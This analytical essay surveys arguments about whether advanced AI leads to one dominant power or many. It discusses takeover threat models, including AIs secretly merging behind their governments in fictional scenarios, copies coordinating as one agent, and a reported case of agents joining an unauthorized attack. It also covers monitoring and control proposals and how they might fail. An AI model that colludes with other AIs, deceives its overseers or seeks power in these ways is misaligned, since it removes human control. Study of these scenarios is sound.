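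The yearly chance might also be zero. Hoffman allows that a singleton could be impossible or too expensive to create, in which case waiting longer makes no difference. History gives little guidance on the size of the chance, because nobody could have governed the whole planet before modern communications. The relevant record is therefore perhaps a century long, and a world with a 1 per cent yearly chance of uniting would have a 37 per cent chance of staying divided for that long. Had the same yearly chance applied throughout the five thousand years in which there have been states, the world would almost certainly have united by now. The chance also depends on what people expect. Hoffman points out that an agent who sees that a singleton is possible might make an extraordinary effort to create one, or to prevent anyone else from doing so.

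### Kokotajlo's argument about hoarded ideas

The singleton hypothesis doesn't include a date by which a singleton must form. In a 2019 post, Daniel Kokotajlo argued more specifically that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage during a takeoff that lasts for years. He assumed that Christiano was right to expect a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

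He first estimated how big a lead the project would need. He thought that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the whole world of 1910, and that several times in the last 300 years the leading power could have beaten the entire world of thirty years earlier. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years. Technology projects already have leads of that length fairly often.

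He then used a simple model to explain how a project could keep its lead. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. It can use its own secret ideas and everything that has been published. The project with the most secrets therefore has more ideas to work with than any other, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Having more ideas also helps it find new ones. In this model, a project can win without innovating faster than everyone else combined.

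Kokotajlo thought a company could keep its secrets for long enough. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but secrets escape much more easily from a whole economy than from one company. He also thought a project could survive for years without selling anything, since DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it. He put the chance that some project or AI would be able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more, even if Christiano was right about the pace.

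In the comments under the post, Christiano objected that companies sell technology because the income lets them develop more of it, so a project that refuses to sell will have less money for computers than its competitors. If AI makes the economy grow very fast, the investors who can afford to support the project one year might be comparatively poor a few years later. Kokotajlo found this at least somewhat plausible, but suggested that a government could tax the booming economy to pay for a secret project. Another commenter suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This would help Kokotajlo's case, since the company could keep both its income and its secrets.

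Other commenters questioned the comparison with Germany. One thought Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel, because the economy of 1910 couldn't have supplied them. Another noted that the thirty-year figure comes from large countries, which were already a large part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 0.001% of the world economy, so it would first have to grow enormously.

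Kokotajlo later found what he considered a bigger mistake. In his early 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he concluded that his "original argument was wrong". He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the leader is 30 ideas ahead and the followers gain 10 ideas a year, which puts them three years behind. If everyone then works ten times faster, the followers gain 100 ideas a year and need less than four months to reach where the leader is now. On Kokotajlo's assumption, the lead required for world domination also gets shorter, but it is still ten times as long as the leader's actual lead, as it was before the speedup.

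| Pace of progress | Time to gain 30 ideas | Lead needed for world domination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 3 years | 30 years |
| 10 times | about 4 months | 3 years |
| 100 times | 11 days | about 4 months |

However fast progress is, the leader needs to be 300 ideas ahead and is only 30 ahead. Faster progress makes the necessary lead sound more achievable, but doesn't by itself bring the project closer to it.

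The number of secret ideas can grow during the takeoff. Kokotajlo compares projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As in the earlier model of two projects, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the delay stays at three seconds. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from published work, that work acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance between them then grows slightly, while the gap in time shrinks greatly.

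So hoarding works only for a project that makes a large share of the world's progress itself. Kokotajlo still thought that 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research might be enough, if it all happened in one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano had agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, though he didn't expect this of a company. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that took over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", not one that went to war with it.

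Beren describes another way for a leader to pull ahead gradually. Larger organizations have more resources to grow further, but eventually their departments and officials start to pursue their own interests. A large AI might avoid much of this. Its parts could also exchange their internal states directly at computer speeds, while people communicate at about one ambiguous word per second. It might therefore keep growing well past the size at which a company or an empire stops. Beren still thinks a singleton is unlikely in the medium term, because weaker AIs could form coalitions against the leader.

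### Copies that act as one agent

The idea that a very large AI would stay united has a precedent in work on brain emulations, or uploaded human minds. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers what happens when such minds can be copied as easily as any other file. He expects some to form superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

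Someone saves an emulation when it is rested, productive and loyal. They test it in staged situations and inspect its software until they are confident of its motives, then make as many copies as they need. Each copy works for a short period, and a fresh copy of the saved state replaces it before its experiences can change its values. Shulman thinks billions of copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, and there could even be one to watch each of the other residents.

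A superorganism could take over without anyone setting out to create one. In an unregulated market, Shulman expects people to keep copying emulations until wages fall to the cost of running the hardware. A group whose members accept deletion can use a copy of a worker at its peak for every short task, and can test new training methods on millions of copies and keep only the best. Even a modest advantage in productivity would let it outbid ordinary emulations for the computers they need to survive. A country could ban this, but if economies double every few weeks, it might soon be unable to defend itself against one that didn't.

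Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy completely but would lose 90 per cent of its inhabitants to the retaliation. Ordinary people would consider this a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new hardware and might regard them as no worse than the deletions it carries out every day.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, but in a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general. Copies of a language model resemble his workers in some ways. They share the same weights, and many start each job from the same state, with no memory of what the others have done. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system called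 Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times faster than a human. When the staff talk about what Agent-4 wants, they mean the whole collective. Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if there are one to five companies, each with a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, "there's basically 10 minds" that get to decide almost everything.

That would be a striking concentration of power, but there would still be ten minds. A million copies of one model aren't necessarily one mind either, because training a model to serve its users doesn't make all its copies aim for the same state of the world. For example, a copy working for a buyer and a copy working for the seller aim for different outcomes.

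Hanson gives a more general reply to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Evolution has produced close agreement on values within a single brain, but much less within a family, a species, a company or a nation. He infers that keeping values aligned gets harder at larger scales, even though the potential gains are huge. Agreement might not be enough, since agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly.

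He also thinks that constantly resetting workers to one saved state would make the group less innovative. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they learn into one mind. The copy that is best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. But if the group keeps its specialists, their values may drift apart as they adapt to their work. Hanson also thinks that emulations could get most of the benefits Shulman describes through property rights and contracts. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

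Hanson's examples all come from evolution and human organizations, where no worker could be restored from a backup, so they can't settle how well Shulman's method would work. But he is right that even if it works, it only shows that organizations could be larger than they are now, which is far short of a world government. The little evidence so far from real AI agents points both ways. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, most of them running the same model, joined an attack on another company that nobody had authorized. Copies can therefore organize themselves without instructions, but roughly 500 of the agents didn't take part.

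### Rivals that merge by agreement

AIs with different goals might also become one agent by making a deal. Suppose two AIs are considering a war over everything there is, and agree that the first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. The war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If they fight, the first can expect 56 per cent of the original total (0.7 × 80) and the second 24 per cent. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gives the first between 56 and 76 per cent, such as 65, provided that they care only about the average amount they get.

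People considering war are in the same position, and they sometimes fight anyway, partly because neither side can trust the other to keep an agreement once the balance of power changes. Hoffman suggests a solution that humans don't have, which is for the stronger AI to change its own goals. If the weaker AI controls 30 per cent of their combined resources, the stronger one might modify itself to want to spend up to 30 per cent of them on what the weaker one values. The weaker AI could then give up its independence, because the stronger one would no longer want to cheat it.

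Alternatively, the two could design a new AI with a mixture of their goals and hand power to it. Something like this happens in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. In Beren's summary, the leading American AI merges with its Chinese rival and they split the world between them. The two governments believe their AIs have helped them negotiate a peace treaty, but the real agreement is between the AIs, and it produces a joint successor, Consensus-1, with goals from both. Consensus-1 later kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

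The other ending of *AI 2027* also includes a deal, in which the stronger American AI offers the Chinese one some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation now. This is closer to a treaty than a merger, since both AIs survive and keep their own goals. Whether it results in a singleton depends on whether anything can enforce the deal.

These stories illustrate how rivals of similar strength could come under one authority without one of them first defeating the rest. They are not evidence that this will happen, because the writers decided that the bargaining would succeed.

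### Enforcement and internal division

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives a better sense of what might go wrong. It starts with three American companies only a month apart in AI development. By the end of its fictional 2027, three AIs have agreed to divide outer space, with one getting half and the others a quarter each. They design their own version of Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement, under cover of an arms control treaty between their governments.

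For this to work, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and those chips have to be a new kind that can't run anything else. Making enough of them takes nearly a year. In the meantime, the treaty requires the world to shut down about 90 per cent of its AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, while intelligence agencies search for hidden data centres. The treaty could collapse at any time before the year is over. Even afterwards, the AIs aren't entirely sure they have given Consensus-1 the goals they agreed on. Kokotajlo says the sequence feels "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although similar things often happen in the war games he runs.

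Enforcement might take fewer resources if rival superorganisms shared inspectors. Shulman suggests that two of them could form joint monitoring teams, with copies from both sides running inside a program that each side can examine. The teams could send only short, public messages, so that they couldn't pass on secrets in code, and would regularly be reset to a saved state. Each side could then let the inspectors go anywhere without worrying that they would become spies. More superorganisms could join until the arrangement covered the whole world and became a singleton. He thinks they would have a strong reason to do this before they spread into space, since unlimited competition could force all of them to adopt risky changes to their own minds. But the plan assumes that every side can already trust its own copies and can check the program that contains the teams.

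The Palladium magazine essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that no arrangement of this kind could last. It claims that minds and states are only ever partly united, and mostly when they face resistance from outside. A large system needs specialized parts, and even if these agree about ultimate values, their practical interests conflict. For example, an army and a treasury both want the country to prosper, but they want different budgets. A power with no rivals would have nothing to hold its parts together, and they would start to compete for control of the whole.

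The essay also mentions the hope that two AIs could read each other's source code and prove that they will both cooperate. It says that attempts to build such systems have failed because of mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. This explanation seems too strong. The theorems rule out certain kinds of complete self-knowledge, but people make agreements that last for decades without proof. An AI might also accept a very good chance that its partner, or its own other half, would keep its word.

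Internal conflict doesn't always end a singleton. Its ministries could quarrel indefinitely, and it would fall only if one of them became strong enough to ignore the central authority or break away, which is how many empires have ended. Bostrom expects surveillance and similar technologies to make this preventable. Palladium predicts that any system of control will decay as the parts learn to evade or capture it. No government has ever ruled without a rival somewhere on Earth, so there is no historical example to support either view.

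## The case that power stays spread among many AIs

Someone can expect AI to be powerful and develop quickly, and still expect power to stay spread among many AIs. In *AI Risk Again*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that some time in the next few centuries the world economy will go through a transition lasting about ten years, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He thinks AI is the most likely cause. But he doubts that one project could grow like this while the rest of the world stayed much the same.

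### The UberTool company

Hanson began his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by asking readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists. The thought experiment, which opens their book, starts with tools that people use to improve other tools. Machine tools, for instance, help to make better microscopes, which might help to make better machine tools. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next one a lot, the whole set can improve quickly, in what Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. These storms usually end soon, and by his count no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

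Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that says it has found a set of tools that are extraordinarily good at improving each other. It plans to spend millions of dollars on them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

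Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming set the standard too low. He would also be suspicious of an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan wouldn't act that way.

The closest real example Hanson knew of was Engelbart's laboratory. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. His team knew long before almost anyone else what computer tools would look like, and it used its own tools to build better ones. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson says that the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. He doubts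 that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because a good tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

One failed laboratory is weak evidence about AI, and Engelbart's tools did not change his researchers' brains, which is roughly why Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed. But the example does show that a loop of mutual improvement, a head start and a leader who understands both are not enough for dominance.

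### Many small innovations

Hanson next considered a race between several firms and asked what makes the best one much better than the second best. The gap tends to be wider if the firms start with unequal resources, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be narrower if there are more competitors, or if they buy from one another, share standards or can see what the others are doing.

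Adding competitors can narrow the leader's advantage, depending on how quality varies between firms. Suppose each firm's quality is a random draw from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. With two firms, the better one leads by 1.13 standard deviations on average. With ten firms, the best leads the second best by 0.54, and with a hundred, by 0.36. If quality is the sum of many small, independent choices, the distribution will be roughly normal. If a few big choices dominate, extreme results may be more common, and adding firms may not narrow the lead. With an exponential distribution, for example, the average gap between the top two stays the same however many firms there are.

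Hanson calls progress lumpy when it comes in a few big steps. In an Overcoming Bias post on how lumpy AI has been, he says lumpiness is the main reason he can see for expecting progress to be local, since a team that makes one big advance might jump far ahead. But research on innovation generally finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says academic progress isn't lumpy in any field when measured by citations. He recognizes exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

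Hanson applied this argument to Bostrom's book in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias. He defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains do these tasks by combining many specialized parts, or modules, and computers do them by combining software modules. A system that innovates well in many fields probably needs thousands of good modules, and one that innovates much better than everybody else needs much better versions of them. Hanson thinks building these would take far more work than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could do.

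Hanson also can't see why such a project would progress faster than the rest of the world, which is already innovating as well as it can. Better software may make it easier to write more software, but people outside the project have software too. If the project keeps its discoveries secret, it can't earn money from them to fund its growth. A clever overall design probably wouldn't give it a large advantage either. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

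Hanson compares the fear of a single superintelligence to a mistake someone in the year 1000 might have made on hearing that industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal. They might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square, commanding everyone to bow down. In reality, industry needed thousands of inventions and has to operate in thousands of places.

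A reader objected that the biggest changes can come from rearranging what already exists. Malcolm McLean's shipping container transformed world trade, although there were already ships, trucks and ports. It did so because ports and shipping lines around the world adopted it, and McLean didn't end up owning them. The objection is a fair point about where progress comes from, but it doesn't help the case for a single winner.

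Large language models are a bigger problem for Hanson. Their developers trained a fairly simple architecture on an enormous amount of text instead of building thousands of separate modules, and the same model learned to translate, write programs and answer legal questions. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, a LessWrong post that scores the two men's predictions, thought Hanson's model implied that deep learning couldn't possibly work.

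Hanson responded to the new systems in *Foom Update* (2022). He accepted that their architecture substantially influenced their performance, though not obviously more than in most earlier AI. He also pointed out that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, and that they did almost nothing to improve themselves. The last point is now out of date, since AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. The small gap between the best systems matters more to whether power stays spread. Even if the architecture behind language models was a single large advance, its inventors published it and every large developer could use it.

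A large breakthrough produces a single winner only if one project can keep it secret. In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson argues that for one AI to overtake the world, its owners would have to stop all other ventures from using the key innovation while the intelligence explosion lasted. The system would also have to be far better in almost every important area, manage enormous coordination problems inside itself, and be an agent with its own plans instead of a tool. Hanson considers this logically possible but very unlike anything in the past, since even the human, farming and industrial revolutions lifted large parts of the world together.

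Hanson's own forecast creates a difficulty for his argument. In an economy that doubles every three months, a project four months ahead of its rivals is 2.5 times as capable as they are, and the same lead gives a larger advantage if the doubling time gets shorter. Hanson thinks an even faster period of growth might follow within a year or two. Power would stay spread at that pace only if discoveries reached other projects within weeks.

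### Whether AIs can share parts

Discoveries spread fastest if a part that works in one AI also works in another. Hanson is thinking of the ordinary software business, where a team that improves a module usually sells access to it. The sale pays for the team's next project, and the customers can build on the improvement.

Yudkowsky doubted that AI projects would share so freely. Commenting on Hanson's list, he said that competitors vary more if their designs differ more, which might counteract the effect of shared standards. He also thought the competitors' aims mattered. Engelbart could share the mouse with other scientists because they wanted similar things and weren't racing for a single prize. AI projects with different values have less reason to cooperate, especially if they expect the winner to get everything.

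The argument about design is largely right about the inside of a neural network, since the numbers that enable one model to do algebra are usually useless when copied into a model with a different structure. But AI companies can learn from each other without exchanging parts, for example by training one model on another's answers. One AI can also use another as a tool even if neither has information about how the other works.

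The argument about aims is harder to answer. A company that expects the first superintelligence to take everything has a strong reason to stop publishing, even if everyone would benefit from all the companies sharing. Expecting a single winner could therefore make that outcome more likely.

### How productive one project would have to be

Christiano also expects AI to spread, but his argument doesn't depend on what intelligence consists of. In his contribution to Grace's reading group, he says that a small group with better technology will usually still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, which is much larger. The group will normally sell or lease the technology, since it is more useful when used on a larger scale. In a war, selling might help the enemy, but the group still has reason to form a coalition and share with its allies. Christiano expects these coalitions to grow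 until "at most a handful" of factions are left.

If a team that spends $1 billion a year becomes 10,000 times more productive, as Christiano thought it would have to, it can do $10 trillion worth of work a year. That is only about an eighth of world output in 2014, which was about $80 trillion.

AI budgets have grown so much that $100 billion a year is now a reasonable figure for a leading project. Such a project would need only a 100-fold productivity gain to do $10 trillion worth of work. The world economy has also grown, to roughly $120 trillion, and world military spending has risen from about $1.8 trillion to nearly $3 trillion. The table shows the productivity gain each project would need.

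| What the project has to match | Project spending $1 billion in 2014 | Project spending $100 billion now |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion of work | 10,000-fold | 100-fold |
| An eighth of world output | 10,000-fold | about 150-fold |
| World military spending | about 1,800-fold | about 30-fold |

With a four-month lead and steady exponential growth, capability then has to double only every 18 days, instead of every nine, to give the leader the advantage it needs. With *p* = 2, the leader has that advantage for the last 29 hours before the blow-up, instead of the last 18 minutes.

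But the calculation assumes that nobody else becomes more productive. Suppose the leader becomes 100 times as productive, and four rivals, who also spend $100 billion each, become 50 times as productive. The leader can then do $10 trillion worth of work, but the rivals together can do $20 trillion worth. The leader's budget has grown since 2014 largely because investors think AI will be valuable, and they have given its rivals more money for the same reason.

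AI projects spend much of their budgets on chips and electricity from other companies. If the leading project suddenly wants a hundred times as much of both, its suppliers can raise their prices and keep part of the gain. A 100-fold improvement in AI research is therefore unlikely to become a 100-fold increase in everything the project can do.

Christiano himself suggested that a small company might still win if the importance of different resources changed abruptly. If AI research suddenly became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He thought a slow change wouldn't matter much, and that better communication and decision-making could make a sudden one less likely. The growth of AI budgets looks like a fairly slow change of this kind, since it took years and several companies joined in. But it left out most of the world,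 because very few organizations can spend $100 billion a year. Christiano's argument still works against a single winner, but it now supports a future with a few very large powers more than one with thousands of small ones.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler questions whether there have to be powerful agents at all. He says that writers on the subject have usually treated AI as a mind with goals, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. He prefers to look at how people develop AI and what it does for them, which is to provide services such as translating a document or recognizing a face. Enough of these services could eventually cover every task that people want done, including developing new services. He calls this comprehensive AI services.

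An intelligence explosion can still happen in Drexler's model. AI research consists of tasks, like any other work. One system might suggest a design, another write the program, a third test it and a fourth collect complaints from users. As AI takes over more of these tasks, research speeds up and all the services improve, including those that do the research. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report, said that Drexler had removed the "self" from recursive self-improvement. No system needs to rewrite itself or have any goal beyond finishing its task.

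Drexler also separates learning a task from performing it. A company can use one system to train a translator and sell only the translator, which doesn't need to be able to learn anything else. It is natural to imagine one AI both learning and translating because people do both with the same brain.

In Drexler's model, self-modifying agents become easier to build as AI improves, but people have less and less reason to build them, because services can already do what they would have wanted the agents for. If someone builds one anyway, it will probably appear in a world that already has superintelligent services. Other people could use these services against it, though he accepts that the services could also help someone build a dangerous agent.

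Critics thought people would want agents anyway. Hanson quotes several of them in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, an Overcoming Bias post from 2019. McCluskey's example is curing cancer. Drexler would have people divide the task into narrower goals, with a lot of help from AI, and check that each was compatible with human welfare. An agent that didn't have to wait for them might find a cure hours or perhaps months sooner. McCluskey hadn't found a case where he expected the delay to create a strong incentive to use an agent, but he thought this one came uncomfortably close.

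The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that integrated systems would work better than collections of narrow services. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task had outperformed ones that engineers had divided into stages. He agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one. Another critic said that many services would need similar abilities, so merging them would be more efficient. Assembling narrow services to do a new task might also require a broad understanding of the world, which those services lack.

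Hanson replied that economists have studied a similar question about companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few enormous monopolies, but most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would become huge. A firm tends to make something itself if the work has to fit closely with its main decisions, or if it would be hard to write a contract for it. Otherwise it's usually better off buying it. Hanson saw no good reason why AI should be different. He added that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider scope will need more.

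So far, the critics have been mostly right about what people buy. The leading AI companies sell general models that can translate, program and give medical advice, and they increasingly sell them as agents that can complete a whole assignment. This suits customers because checking every step takes up the time they wanted to save. Drexler's separation of learning from competence has held up better. A company normally trains a model before releasing it, and the released model doesn't change its own weights as it works.

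But the critics' argument is about whether AI will consist of agents or services, not how many agents there will be. Even if one integrated agent is better than a thousand narrow services, five companies could each build one, and none would necessarily rule the others.

### General intelligence from a network of agents

A more recent version of the distributed view assumes that AI agents will be widespread. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform. They say most safety work assumes that AGI will be a single system, but they think it could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general intelligence by itself.

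Their example is a report on a company's finances. One agent takes the assignment and asks a second to search for news and official filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to look for trends. The first then combines the results into a summary. The group can produce the report even if no member could alone. A group with enough agents and enough different skills might be able to do anything a person can.

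The researchers expect this largely because it's cheaper. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose one that is good enough. Even if the best model becomes much cheaper, a specialized one may still cost slightly less. The result could be a market with a huge number of specialists and software that assigns each job to one of them. The agents also need a common way to communicate, so standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents find and use tools or other agents, may be as important as improvements in the agents themselves.

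How soon a patchwork AGI appears would depend on how easily companies can replace human work with agents. If this remains difficult, the network of agents will stay sparse, but if it becomes easy, the network could grow faster than anyone can make it safe. General intelligence might also appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing up tasks, and people might not notice. The researchers suggest watching for groups of agents that can routinely solve a wide range of problems that no member can solve alone.

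Part of their case is that individual models have uneven abilities. They note, for example, that most models could not reliably do software tasks that would take a person more than three hours. That limit has risen quickly. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of tasks that would take a person at least sixteen hours. As single models become more capable, fewer tasks require a group, and the case for a patchwork depends more on cost.

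The hypothesis also concerns where general intelligence first appears, which may have little bearing on who ends up with power. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents to corporations, which can act as one and have aims that differ from their members'. Like Beren, they think AIs might coordinate better than people, and they add that every agent could deal directly with one coordinator. These advantages would make a network more capable but also help it behave like a single agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on governing economies of AI agents, takes up the hypothesis and proposes monitoring for general intelligence in both single systems and networks. Testing each agent separately could miss what they can do together.

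### A few rivals or a large population

A world of many AIs could have five powerful AIs or five million, and the conditions for stability are very different.

A few rivals can stay independent if none of them can defeat the others before they respond. Each needs to know roughly what the others are building and be able to survive a surprise attack. The rivals also need to be able to catch up with the leader or join forces against it. Joining forces is an option with three equal powers. If one becomes 50 per cent stronger, the other two are still stronger together, by 2 to 1.5. With only two powers, the weaker one has no ally to turn to. But when there are few powers, a merger is easier to negotiate, and a single theft or breakthrough can upset the balance.

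A large population of AIs can be stable because no single member is very important, which is how Hanson pictures the future. His *AI Risk Again* argues that large organizations are already superintelligences in a sense, compared with individual humans. Their leaders keep some of the gains, and occasionally there is a coup, but competition keeps the losses tolerable. He thinks humans could bear to lose two or four times as much to AIs as they now lose to human leaders. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each would be only a small part of the world.

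For power to stay spread among many AIs, new competitors must be able to enter the market, and there must be enough niches that no single AI is best at everything. Somebody also has to protect property and enforce contracts. Counting the agents isn't enough to show that power is spread. If five million agents all depend on three companies for their models and computers, those companies may have most of the power.

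Tomašev and colleagues propose rules that could help prevent one group from controlling a large population of AI agents. Agents would trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, and each would have a permanent identity linked to its legal owner. Monitors would look for "intelligence cores", stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information. If a group began to monopolize computing power, or an agent created new agents too quickly, the market could automatically quarantine the agents responsible and limit their resources. The rules would also tax excessive accumulation of computing power and provide a way to pause most activity in an emergency. The researchers think such a market might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than they can understand what happens inside one system.

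These rules need an enforcer that is more powerful than any group of agents. If each large country enforces them separately, there are again a few rivals, and each may be tempted to relax its limits to get ahead. If one authority enforces them everywhere and nobody can challenge it, that authority may itself be a singleton.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested a different solution in a 2007 talk, part of which a commenter transcribed under Grace's post. Humans and AIs would follow a constitution that protected everyone's rights. Humans would probably be too slow to monitor the AIs, so the AIs would monitor each other, and all would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke the law. If the AIs could stop every offender, the result might also be a singleton, which Bostrom thought a shared moral code could create. If they could stop only weak offenders and had to bargain with strong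 ones, as countries do now, the world would still be multipolar. But the constitution would then protect it least when one AI was close to dominating the rest.

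## Why self-enhancement looks paradoxical when building better AIs does not

Arguments for a single winner usually assume that the leading AI rewrites its own code, which many people find hard to believe even if they accept that AIs could design better AIs. A blacksmith can use a crude hammer to make a better one, and engineers have always used old machines to build new ones. But a mind that makes itself smarter seems paradoxical, because it has to find each improvement with the same intelligence it is trying to improve.

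The objection affects how many AIs to expect. A single AI that improves itself ten times is still one AI, but if progress comes from AIs building other AIs, ten rounds could leave eleven AIs, and their goals may conflict.

The sense of paradox mixes together doubts about whether a system can design anything more capable than itself, whether it could have good grounds for trusting the result, and whether it would want such a thing to exist.

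### Can a system design something more capable than itself?

Evolution shows that a less intelligent process can produce an intelligent thing. Chalmers points out that it had no intelligence or foresight and still produced human brains, and he infers that people, who have both, should be able to produce human-level AI much faster. An opponent can reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complex to repeat, but this would weaken only the inference about AI.

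Game programs are an example on a smaller scale. In the 1950s the computer scientist Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that learned to play better than he did, and programs that learn chess and Go by playing against themselves have since become far better than any human. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents* that humans designed the learning algorithms, which stayed the same while the players improved. The designers had to know how to make a program learn, but they didn't have to be great players.

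This is possible partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a designer with a good test can try thousands of changes without knowing which will help, and keep the ones that pass. The test has to work even for results that are better than the designer could have produced. The final score is such a test in Go. With a legal strategy or a philosophical argument, the designer may have only their own judgement to go on, and may end up keeping whatever sounds best.

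Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because people can't easily improve reproduction to get more intelligent babies. Copying a human brain in software may not be either, since a more accurate copy is no smarter. But programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers who build human-level AI with machine learning can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers expects human-level AI to come from an extendible method, or from a method that soon leads to one.

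In his formal version of Good's argument, each machine in the series creates the next. No machine has to change itself, so someone who finds self-enhancement paradoxical can still accept the argument.

The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th passes a hundred times the starting level. But Chalmers recognizes that the gains might shrink. If they halved each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total gain would stay below 22 per cent (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …), however many generations there were.

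In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the gains will shrink. Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Turing, whose somewhat greater ability led to the computer, while an average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of a field, when easy ideas remained. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers can avoid this confusion by replacing intelligence with any ability that helps create more of itself, such as programming, but he still needs the gains in that ability not to shrink.

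Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first, so finding new ideas tends to get harder. He also mentions bottlenecks. If only nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up, the whole algorithm can never become more than ten times as fast. A smarter researcher still faces these limits, because they come from the problem.

These are good reasons to doubt that improvements would continue at the same pace for long. But they apply equally to an AI that improves itself and an AI that builds another one, so they can't explain why only self-improvement seems paradoxical.

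### Better science without smarter scientists

J. Storrs Hall, who writes on AI and nanotechnology, reported that some AI researchers called self-improving AI "the bootstrap fallacy". In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, he looked for systems that keep building on what they have learned without stalling, and considered biological evolution and the scientific community. In both cases, the system improves more than its individual members do. An animal can't improve its own genes, and a scientist's IQ is quite stable through life. Hall suggested that the average IQ of scientists may have fallen since Galileo's day, because there are so many more of them. Science improves because its stock of knowledge grows, and each new instrument or method can help many scientists at once. Hall expected a self-improving AI to look a lot like the scientific community, but to run faster.

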